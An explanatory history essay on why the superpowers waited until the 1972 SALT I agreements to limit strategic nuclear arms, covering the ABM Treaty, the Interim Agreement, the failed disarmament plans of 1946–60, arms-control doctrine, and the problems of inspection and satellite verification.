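# Why the superpowers did not limit strategic nuclear arms until 1972

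## What was agreed in 1972 and why the date needs explaining

On 26 May 1972, in Moscow, US president Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement set a five-year freeze on the number of launchers each country had for such missiles. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in which the two governments negotiated them. These were the first limits the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted on the forces with which each could destroy the other, although the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 and both countries had possessed nuclear weapons since 1949.

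Historians and former officials disagree about why the superpowers took until 1972 to limit strategic nuclear arms. Part of the answer depends on what the two governments agreed, which was a good deal about missile defences but rather little about missiles themselves.

### The weapons and the basic notions

Strategic arms are nuclear weapons able to reach the other superpower's homeland. In 1972 the main kinds were long-range bombers, submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), most of which were in underground silos. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. A warhead is a single nuclear explosive delivered to a target. One missile may carry several warheads, and by 1972 the United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which go to separate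 targets. An agreement that counts launchers treats a silo whose missile carries three warheads the same as a silo whose missile carries one.

Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, gave the standard definitions of the strategic terms in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* in San Francisco on 18 September 1967 (McNamara, 1967). A first-strike capability is the ability to eliminate the other side's means of retaliation, not just to shoot first. Whatever survives to retaliate is the second-strike force. "Assured destruction" is the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, with an average yield above one megaton (a million tons of TNT), and that 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. On those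 figures, the United States could lose four fifths of its alert weapons and still have the 400 it needed, provided that the rest arrived.

When both countries have such a force, each can destroy the other's society even after being attacked first. In this state of mutual vulnerability, neither country gains anything by starting a nuclear war, and neither has to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing the ability to retaliate.

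A missile defence can look threatening because it helps a country far more if that country attacks first. Suppose that country A has 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, and country B has 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If B attacks first, 800 warheads get through and A's defence hardly matters. If A attacks first and destroys 850 of B's missiles, only 150 remain, and A's interceptors might stop them all. B cannot know whether A plans to attack first, so the obvious remedy is to build more missiles. McNamara expected Moscow to react this way. In a passage of his 1967 announcement quoted in the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*, he argued that if the United States built a heavy defence, the Soviets would want to "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage".

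McNamara had put this reasoning to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in New Jersey that June. The National Security Archive (2021), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused".

The dates also depend on whether one means disarmament, which abolishes weapons or cuts them deeply, or arms limitation, which caps or shapes forces that both sides keep. SALT I was arms limitation, and its freeze did not by itself oblige either country to scrap any offensive missiles.

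### The ABM Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) barred each country from building an ABM defence of its whole territory or a base for one. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold at most 100 interceptors on 100 launchers, for a total of 200 interceptors per country. The negotiators also agreed that the centres of the two areas would be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that a country could not merge them into a regional shield.

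Much of the treaty concerns radars. A country that had built the large radars for a nationwide defence could add the interceptors later, so the treaty confined ABM radars to the permitted areas and test ranges and restricted their number, power or location. It also banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. Each side relied on "national technical means", its own satellites and sensors, to check compliance.

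The treaty had a modest practical effect on the Soviet Union and a larger one on the United States. According to the letter with which Secretary of State William Rogers sent both agreements to Nixon (Department of State, 1972), the Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. The United States could finish the site it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect ICBM silos, but had to abandon another it had begun near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Neither country had started on the other site that the treaty allowed it. The Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field and Congress would not pay for a defence of Washington, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that reduced each country's allowance to one area, and so to 100 interceptors, and it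 came into force on 24 May 1976.

Even 200 perfect interceptors could have stopped only 200 warheads, and each side had well over 1,500 missile launchers. The treaty thus deliberately kept both societies open to retaliation. It had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States withdrew in 2002.

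### The Interim Agreement

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) bars both countries from starting work on additional fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but it contains no figure for ICBMs. An agreed statement lets them complete launchers already under construction. The familiar numbers come from the American side. Rogers gave 1,054 launchers for the United States and an estimate of "about 1,618" for the Soviet Union, including launchers still under construction. Other counts differ slightly. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation who later wrote the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*, gives a total of 2,348 Soviet missile launchers, which implies 1,608 ICBMs. The difference of ten launchers has no military importance, but the Soviet ceiling rested on an American estimate.

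The two governments specified the numbers for submarines in a protocol. Each had a baseline and could exceed it, up to a ceiling, only by retiring an older launcher for each new one.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, baseline | 656 | 740 |
| All missile launchers at the baseline | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
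| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

The United States could reach its ceiling of 710 by trading in 54 old ICBMs, which would have left its total at 1,710. The Soviet Union had to retire 210 older launchers to reach 950. The agreement also banned converting silos for light or older missiles to hold modern heavy ones, a rule aimed at the Soviet SS-9, the largest missile of the day. The two sides understood that modernised silos would grow by no more than 10–15 percent.

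So the United States accepted, for five years, a freeze that left the Soviet Union with over a third more missile launchers. It could do this because of what the agreement did not count:

- Long-range bombers, of which the United States had about 600 in 1967 by McNamara's figures, and in which it still held the lead.
- Warheads per missile. Rogers noted that the United States remained free to convert its launchers for two new missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, both of which carried MIRVs.
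- Forward-based aircraft, meaning shorter-range American planes in Europe and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory. Moscow had wanted these in and Washington had refused, on the ground that they served to defend allies.
- Mobile ICBMs, which neither side yet had. The American delegation dropped its demand for a ban and declared that it would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

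The two sides also disagreed about British and French submarines. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, stated that the Soviet Union could add submarines if America's NATO allies enlarged their fleets. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected the claim. Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing, and Smith rejected it again.

The Interim Agreement took effect on 3 October 1972, together with the ABM Treaty, and was due to expire five years later. In September 1977, while still negotiating a successor, both governments announced that they would keep observing it.

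Rogers, who was asking Congress to approve the two agreements, called them together the most important step in arms limitation that the United States had ever taken. Garthoff's assessment is less enthusiastic and probably fairer. He considers the ABM Treaty a significant achievement, though one made easier by both sides' doubts that the available defences were worth their cost, and he thinks the Interim Agreement was not significant as arms control. If he is right, an explanation of the date that deals only with the numbers of offensive missiles leaves out the more significant agreement.

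### The 321 months before the signing

Most dates from 1964 onwards in the following table come from *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| August 1957 | First successful Soviet ICBM test |
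| June 1963 | Hotline Agreement |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| January 1964 | The United States proposes a verified freeze on strategic missiles, bombers and defences |
| December 1966 | The United States proposes talks on strategic arms |
| January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty |
| March 1967 | President Lyndon Johnson announces that Kosygin is willing to begin discussions |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Johnson announces an agreement to hold talks |
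| 20 August 1968 | The Soviet Union begins its invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| 20 January 1969 | Nixon takes office; the Soviet Foreign Ministry declares itself willing to talk |
| 17 November 1969 | The talks open in Helsinki |
| 20 May 1971 | Both governments announce an understanding on what the agreements will cover |
| 30 September 1971 | Agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war |
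| 26 May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement |

The Moscow signing came about 321 months after Hiroshima. That starting point is debatable, since the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and nobody could have limited ICBMs before they existed. But even counting from the first ICBM test, the wait was 177 months. During that time the same two governments signed agreements about testing, outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. They were able to reach nuclear agreements with each other, but for some reason they did not limit their own strategic forces until 1972.

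"Why so late?" runs together three questions that may well have different answers.

The two governments did not seriously discuss limits on strategic arms until the mid-1960s, which accounts for some 221 of the 321 months of delay, more than two thirds. Washington and Moscow did exchange proposals in those years, but for general and complete disarmament, with strategic weapons as one item among many. According to the FAS history, the United States was the first to suggest separating strategic arms limits from general disarmament, at a disarmament conference in Geneva in January 1964. There was no failed negotiation over limits before then, so the earlier delay can only be explained by showing why the two governments did not take up limits as a separate subject.

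After Washington raised the idea, another 70 months passed before talks opened in November 1969. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze proposed in 1964 because the United States was then ahead in numbers, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Moscow then hedged on the proposal of December 1966 and agreed to talks only in the middle of 1968. The invasion of Czechoslovakia, the best-known cause of delay, came after 55 of the 70 months had already passed.

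The talks then lasted 30 months, and the two sides spent the first 18 settling what the agreements would cover. Their arsenals were very different, and the delegations disagreed about which weapons were "strategic". In December 1970, as the historians Garrity and Mahan recount in *Nixon and Arms Control*, Moscow formally proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, with offensive weapons left for later. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger insisted on linking the two. They broke the deadlock through private talks between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, which they hid from their own delegation. The agreement on what to cover was announced on 20 May 1971, and working out the terms took the remaining 12 months.

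The proposed explanations cover different parts of this record, and several could be true together. Governments may have wasted the early years on plans for complete disarmament that neither side could accept. Verification may have been an obstacle for as long as it required sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. In one popular account, Moscow would not freeze its forces until it approached parity, or rough equality, with the United States. In another, ideas mattered most, because American and Soviet leaders first had to become convinced that missile defences were worth limiting, perhaps with help from scientists from both sides who met during the Cold War. The Vietnam War, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the policy review that Nixon ordered on taking office could explain a delay of months or a few years in the late 1960s, but hardly the lack of an agreement in the 1950s. China's quarrel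 with Moscow and its opening to Washington may have affected the timing of the final bargain. Domestic politics mattered too, above all in the US Senate, which had to consent to any treaty and whose members were divided over the American ABM programme.

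## Plans for complete nuclear disarmament, 1946–1960

From 1946 to 1960 American and Soviet diplomats mostly argued about how to abolish nuclear weapons and hardly discussed how many each country might keep. They began in the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states that the General Assembly created in January 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons. The commission's mandate included eliminating these weapons from national armaments.

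### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The American plan grew out of the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international agency run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The United States would give up its secrets gradually. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) lists at least four points for disclosure, beginning with what other governments needed to know to judge whether the plan could work. President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly adviser to earlier presidents, to present the proposal. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own, and Baruch added the threat of sanctions.

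On 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, but states could still run research reactors and produce some power under licence. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the plan.

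Baruch expected international ownership to simplify inspection. If only the Authority could run nuclear plants, any other plant that inspectors found would be a violation, and they would not have to work out what it was for.

Baruch insisted most on punishment. Governments would fix penalties in advance for offences ranging from possession of a bomb to interference with the Authority's work, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. He wanted punishment to be swift because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

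Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an "adequate" system of control was in effective operation and punishments for violations were in place. Baruch gave no date for this and left the stages to a future charter. He also made the American contribution subject to the country's constitutional processes, which gave the Senate a say.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a draft convention of seven short articles that reversed the order of steps in Baruch's plan. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, an official Soviet collection, prints the full text (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986).

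| | Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | Soviet draft, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| First obligation | States hand over control of uranium and dangerous plants | States renounce the use, production and storage of atomic weapons |
| End of the American stockpile | After controls and punishments are working, with no date | Within three months of the convention's entry into force |
| Inspection | By the Authority, with free access | None |
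| Punishment | International penalties, without a veto | Each state's own laws, due within six months |
| What the United States has in the meantime | Bombs, plants and most of its secrets | Plants and know-how, but no bombs |
| What the Soviet Union has in the meantime | No bombs, and a programme passing under international control | No bombs, but a programme that nobody inspects |

In June 1947 the Soviet government added inspections to its disarmament plan. It proposed an International Control Commission with its own inspectors, who would visit mines and plants periodically and could make special inspections if they suspected a violation. But states would keep their plants, and the commission could only recommend punishments to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

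In a speech of 14 February 1947, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko defended banning atomic weapons before a full system of control was in place. He argued that such a system would take time to design even if the work went smoothly, and that the ban should not wait for it. He accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, and added that no country could keep one indefinitely. The majority on the Atomic Energy Commission had already held, in draft findings of December 1946 that the Wilson Center (1946) has published in translation, that a ban alone could not protect the states that obeyed it.

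The commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote helps explain why Moscow cared so much about the veto, since it could expect to face a similar majority on any later question of punishment. The Soviet delegate repeated his objection on this point on the day of the vote, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. By early 1947 the plan was effectively dead, though token debate went on into 1948, according to OSTI's *International control*, part of an official American history of the atomic bomb project.

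### Why the order mattered

A real problem lay beneath the quarrel. Suppose one country, the leader, has bombs, and another, the follower, is trying to build them.

If control comes first, the follower lets foreigners map its mines and laboratories and gives up its own programme while the leader still has its bombs. The leader might then decide the controls are inadequate, or its legislature might refuse the next stage, and the follower would have lost its programme and its secrecy for nothing. If disarmament comes first, the leader destroys its bombs while the follower's laboratories stay closed, and the follower may soon have the only bombs in the world. Either order leaves one of them exposed for a time, so the leader wants control first and the follower wants disarmament first.

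Dismantling bombs and setting up inspection at the same time, as Moscow proposed in 1948, only partly solves the problem, because a government can dismantle bombs in three months but an international inspectorate may take years to set up. Disarming in small stages is more promising, because neither country risks much at any step before the last. Twenty hidden bombs make little difference when each country has 1,000, but they give one country a monopoly after both have declared that they have none. Inspection therefore has to improve as the stockpiles shrink, and before abolition each country needs to be close to certain that the other has hidden no bombs.

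This argument fits 1946 well but needs some amendment after August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. From then on the Americans led in nuclear weapons and the Soviets in ground forces, so each wanted disarmament to start with the other's strength. In February 1955, when Moscow called for the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks, US officials told reporters that this would upset the balance between the American stockpile and the Soviet "mass armies", according to a newspaper story in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

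The leader's preference for control also lasted for many years after the American monopoly ended. Soviet governments resisted inspection both when they were behind and when they claimed to be ahead in missiles. Secrecy was a Soviet military asset whichever side had more weapons, so the dispute over inspectors was harder to settle than the simple model would lead one to expect.

### The near-agreement of May 1955

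The two sides came closest to agreement in the spring of 1955, in a five-power subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. Britain and France had proposed in June 1954 to cut conventional forces in stages and to eliminate nuclear weapons after the last cut. On 19 April 1955, seeking a compromise with Moscow, they moved the elimination of nuclear weapons forward to the point when three quarters of the conventional cuts were complete. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the US government's arms control agency, points out that the United States and Canada withheld approval until they had seen the Soviet response.

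The Soviet government replied on 10 May and accepted most of the Western proposals. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said that day that it looked too good to be true. Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, listed the concessions in the House of Commons on 13 June (Hansard, 1955). The Soviet government accepted the Western ceilings on armed forces, which were between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted the three-quarters rule and a single control body whose powers would grow as disarmament went on.

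The Soviet plan allowed one year for each stage, required the closure of all overseas bases, and left violations to the Security Council, where the veto applied. Nutting doubted whether the control body would have enough power, and called this "the nub of the whole question". In the same document, the Soviet Union conceded that governments could hide nuclear weapons from any international control, and that an agreement that ignored this would create a false sense of security. Yet it still called for complete nuclear disarmament, which Clemens and Griffiths see as a contradiction. Moscow proposed to get around this by first settling the main political disputes and placing observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. As trust grew, states would either allow full inspection or no longer need it.

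The United States never took up the offer. The US State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists two National Security Council meetings, on 26 May and 30 June, on a disarmament report by Harold Stassen, President Dwight Eisenhower's special assistant for the subject. At the Geneva summit in July, the Western leaders did not mention the positions their delegates had argued for that spring, and Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial photography instead. On 6 September, Stassen announced a "reservation" on every American disarmament position from before the summit. The government did not finish its policy review until November 1956, fourteen months later.

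This retreat can reasonably be defended. If inspectors could not find hidden bombs, as Moscow itself now said, the old American position was unsafe, and Stassen did call for research into better methods of control. But Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concludes from declassified American documents that inspection was not the only obstacle, because the United States did not want an agreement at the time. He puts this in terms of game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides would prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race, but each is afraid of disarming alone. Better inspection or a gradual exchange of concessions might then make an agreement possible. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers the arms race even to disarmament that the other side honours, so no sequence of steps will help.

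Potyarkin and Kortunov had made a cruder version of this charge. They wrote that the Western powers abandoned their own proposals as soon as Moscow accepted them, and did so again in 1956, when the Soviet Union offered to cut conventional forces separately and the West objected that the offer left out nuclear weapons. Both episodes happened, and Clemens and Griffiths record them too, but the Soviet account omits the conditions Moscow attached. In July 1956, for instance, Gromyko accepted Western force levels for the great powers only if other states had no more than 200,000 men, at a time when West Germany was planning an army of 500,000.

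In 1957 the subcommittee turned to partial measures, such as a nuclear test ban and inspection zones in Europe. But the Western governments presented their measures as a package, and Moscow had to accept all of it before any part could take effect. On 27 August the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, attacked the talks for ninety minutes, and his government then refused to continue them in the subcommittee.

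### General and complete disarmament, 1959–60

On 18 September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the UN General Assembly that states should abolish all their armed forces within four years. The British foreign secretary had outlined a more cautious plan the day before, but Khrushchev's drew more attention. In November the Assembly endorsed "general and complete disarmament" as a goal.

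Khrushchev's plan had three stages. States would disband their armed forces by the end of the second stage but destroy their nuclear weapons, missiles and military aircraft only in the third, so for a time they would have nuclear weapons and nobody to operate them. Inspectors would have free access to everything only once disarmament was complete. After that, each country would keep a police force with light firearms.

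A Ten-Nation Committee, with five Western and five communist members, met in Geneva on 15 March 1960 to discuss the Soviet plan and a Western one. The old dispute over inspection resumed almost at once. The communist delegates complained that the West wanted control first and disarmament later, and the Western delegates replied that Moscow would allow inspection only after disarmament. The Soviet Union would not let inspectors check the initial figures for each state's reductions, so they could have watched a country destroy 100 missiles without knowing whether it had started with 200 or 500. Moscow also wanted the stages to follow a fixed timetable, while the West wanted to review the results of each stage before starting the next.

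In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit collapsed. The revised plan that Moscow circulated on 2 June moved the destruction of all missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons from the last stage to the first. France had argued for destroying these first, so Moscow could present the change as a concession. But the first stage now also included the closure of all foreign bases. Together these steps would have removed the main American and British deterrent before general inspection began.

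The American delegate, Frederick Eaton, went home to work out changes to the Western position, and Zorin knew to expect them within days. On 27 June the communist delegations walked out anyway, after the Polish chairman had refused to let any Western delegate speak. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American historian of the negotiations whom Clemens and Griffiths quote, was unimpressed by the new American paper and thought it had been put together with liberal use of "paste and scissors".

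### Did either government want its own plan?

A government's sincerity about disarmament can be tested by what it does when the other side accepts its terms. In May 1955 the Soviet Union came close to accepting American terms, and the United States then withdrew them. No Western government accepted a Soviet plan, so the evidence about Soviet sincerity is less direct.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, discusses Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show that both men paid close attention to the wording of proposals at the UN. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were criticising this, and Stalin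 let him add a call for international inspection. Holloway does not think this proves that they considered an agreement possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its nuclear monopoly, and for that they needed a coherent proposal of their own. Forty years later Andrei Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

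The Soviet offer of 1955 is harder to dismiss as propaganda, because it served that purpose poorly. Clemens and Griffiths note that the admission about hidden weapons undercut the communist peace movement's simple demand to ban the bomb, and that Soviet newspapers made little of Stassen's reservation, which they could easily have exploited. They suspect that Moscow was trying to improve relations with the West in general. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, the main report of the same project, say that the public record cannot settle whether Moscow would also have let inspectors in; fear of nuclear war might have led Soviet leaders to want real limits, or only the calmer atmosphere that came from talking about them.

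The plans of 1959–60 look less serious than those of 1955. Clemens and Griffiths judge that all the comprehensive Soviet plans after 1956 contained one-sided measures that would have crippled Western security. This evidence suggests that neither government was ready to abolish its nuclear weapons in 1946 or 1960, and that Washington was not ready in 1955 either. The sequencing problem was real, but solving it would probably not have been enough to bring about disarmament.

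### From disarmament to arms control

In November and December 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attack. The Western governments hoped to keep to technical questions about how to watch airfields and missile sites, while the Soviet delegation wanted to discuss troop cuts and nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference ended without agreement. The idea of preventing surprise attack had more lasting influence than the talks themselves, because two governments can reduce that danger without abolishing any weapons. Missiles hidden in submarines, for instance, may be worth keeping because they can survive a first strike.

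Two books published in 1961 developed this idea into a doctrine. *Strategy and Arms Control*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less costly to prepare for. Under this definition, an agreement could reduce the number of weapons, leave it unchanged, or even allow more of the safer kinds. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, argued in *The Control of the Arms Race* that the security of states mattered more than the quantity of arms, and that a stable balance between armed rivals was a proper aim of policy.

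This way of thinking eases the sequencing problem. Neither side has to go through a stage in which it is defenceless, and inspection only has to catch cheating large enough to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Twenty hidden missiles would not threaten that ability in a country with several hundred missiles that could survive an attack.

Governments took up arms control while still proposing complete disarmament. On 25 September 1961 President John Kennedy presented the UN General Assembly with the most detailed American plan yet for general and complete disarmament. The next day he signed the law that created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

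In 1958 the Soviet Union rejected what it saw as a limit on one strategic weapon, separate from total disarmament, because the two sides' forces were so unequal. In letters to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, Eisenhower had suggested ending the use of outer space for testing missiles. Moscow took this as a proposal to ban the intercontinental missile alone. In its reply of 15 March, which Potyarkin and Kortunov reprint, the Soviet government objected that it needed such missiles to retaliate against American territory, whereas the United States could still attack the Soviet Union with bombers and shorter-range missiles from foreign bases. The exchange is evidence against the view that the superpowers failed to limit strategic arms before the 1960s because nobody had told them that limits were worth having.

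The doctrine would not have been much use at the start either. In 1946 a cap on existing forces would have made the American nuclear monopoly legally binding, and for most of the next decade the Soviet Union had little with which to strike the United States, so there was no balance to stabilise. The lack of the doctrine could have mattered from about August 1957, when the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile, until January 1964, when Washington offered a freeze. That is 77 of the 221 months between Hiroshima and the freeze offer.

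Soviet leaders had not yet accepted that the two countries would keep nuclear missiles indefinitely. In September 1962 Gromyko agreed for the first time that both might keep a small number of intercontinental missiles as a safeguard while they disarmed, but only until the end of the second stage of a plan for abolishing them. When Western diplomats asked for details, his delegation refused to discuss any until the diplomats had accepted the principle.

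## Verification: from inspectors to satellites

One explanation of the delay is that neither government would limit its strategic arms until it could check that the other was complying. In the 1950s that seemed to require inspectors or aircraft inside Soviet territory, and the Soviet government refused to admit them. From August 1960 American satellites could photograph the country, and both governments relied on satellites to verify the agreements they signed in 1972. Verification is a good explanation of which arms they limited, but a much weaker one of why they waited until 1972.

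### Inspectors or spies

American governments usually asked for inspectors, whom Soviet governments usually called spies. Both positions were reasonable, since an inspector who counts missiles also learns where they are. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1951 CIA estimate which recognised that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

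Inspection was more dangerous for the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it had few missiles that could reach the United States, and American planners who knew where they all were might have hoped to destroy them in a first strike. A top-secret American paper of 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite in their online appendix, names this danger as the main Soviet objection to inspectors. The second objection was that Soviet leaders disliked having any authority on their soil that they did not control.

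Secrecy also hid Soviet weakness. In 1960 the Soviet Union appeared to be overtaking the United States in ICBMs, and inspectors would have shown that it was not. Even in the 1980s, when the Soviet arsenal was enormous, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze thought his country's resistance to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. This would have helped to warn of a surprise attack but would not have limited any weapons. Moscow rejected it as a cover for spying. The United States also stood to gain more from the exchange, because Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings.

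In the talks on banning nuclear tests, the two governments got as far as bargaining over the number of inspections. Instruments outside a country could detect tests in the air or the sea, but could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Moscow argued at first that each visit should be voluntary, since compulsory visits would amount to espionage. The State Department's *December 1962* lists a record, dated December 28, of Khrushchev accepting on-site inspections in principle. In January 1963 he also agreed to move two automatic seismic stations, as Kennedy had asked.

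| | Inspections per year, early 1963 |
|---|---|
| Soviet offer | two or three |
| American demand, first reduction | ten |
| American demand, final figure | seven |

The Soviet offer of three visits became public on 20 January, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Bends on Nuclear Inspections*. Washington said it needed seven to deter secret underground tests of less than five kilotons, The Harvard Crimson reported that March. But the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many were necessary, so seven was hardly a scientific minimum. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind for which Washington wanted inspectors.

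Moscow did agree, in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, to inspections of bases in Antarctica, where it had few military secrets. Washington was not always willing to open its own installations either. A senior American official later told the journalist John Newhouse that inspectors counting each side's missiles would have been no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

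### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from quarrels of this kind. They argue that an arms agreement must be transparent enough that a cheating state is likely to be caught. It must also be secure, meaning that monitoring does not reveal so much that the monitoring state would prefer to break the agreement and use the information to attack or build more weapons.

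In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, their condition for an agreement that the first state will keep is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has failed so far. S is the total benefit of the agreement to both states, which sets the largest possible reward for compliance. G is what the cheating state gains if it arms successfully instead of being punished, and k is what the effort costs. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from cheating.

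If λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1, the chance of detection must be at least about 33 percent when G is 50 and about 89 percent when G is 100. G is low for a cap on large arsenals, where a few hidden bombs matter little, and high for abolition.

If a state can see enough of its rival's arms with its own satellites and spies, the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which neither admits inspectors. Otherwise, the rival has to let inspectors in. Inspectors are more likely to detect cheating, but they may also learn where the missiles are, how well they are guarded and what else is at the site. If the least access that would reassure one state is more than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement.

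Earlier scholars had mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks could block agreements only because of this trade-off. Without it, each government could have accepted as much inspection as the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded.

### What satellites could see

Corona, an American reconnaissance satellite programme led by the CIA, flew its first successful mission in August 1960. The one-day mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than U-2 aircraft had in four years, according to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007). The satellites dropped their film to earth in capsules, and analysts in Washington might wait days to see it. Corona covered huge areas and could show buildings, submarines and aircraft, though often without technical detail. A second satellite, Gambit, first flew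 in 1963 and took close-up photographs of places that Corona had found. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes how analysts combined photographs from both satellites with intercepted radio signals from missile tests.

The US government journal *National Reconnaissance* (2012) credits Corona with giving the United States an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles. By 1968 American analysts were willing to state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the previous year, because they were sure Corona would have photographed any.

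Moscow had long wanted to ban reconnaissance satellites, but in the autumn of 1963 it no longer pressed for a ban hard enough to block a UN agreement on general principles of space law. By then it was launching its own camera satellites, and that summer Khrushchev had offered to show pictures of the United States to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. American officials reviewed this evidence in a top-secret memorandum of January 1964, later released by the CIA, *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* (1964). They concluded that the Soviet government was "prepared for the moment to live with" American satellites, in part because it had no practical way to stop them.

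Some American officials wanted to formalise this tolerance. In June 1964 Adrian Fisher, of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested an international organisation to store photographs that both countries would submit. The CIA's *Meeting on Disclosure of U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Program and Capabilities* (1964) records that the CIA preferred the "tacit acceptance now prevailing" because it feared that an official announcement might provoke Moscow into objecting again. The US government did not publicly admit that it photographed other countries from space until 1 October 1978 (National Security Archive, 2007).

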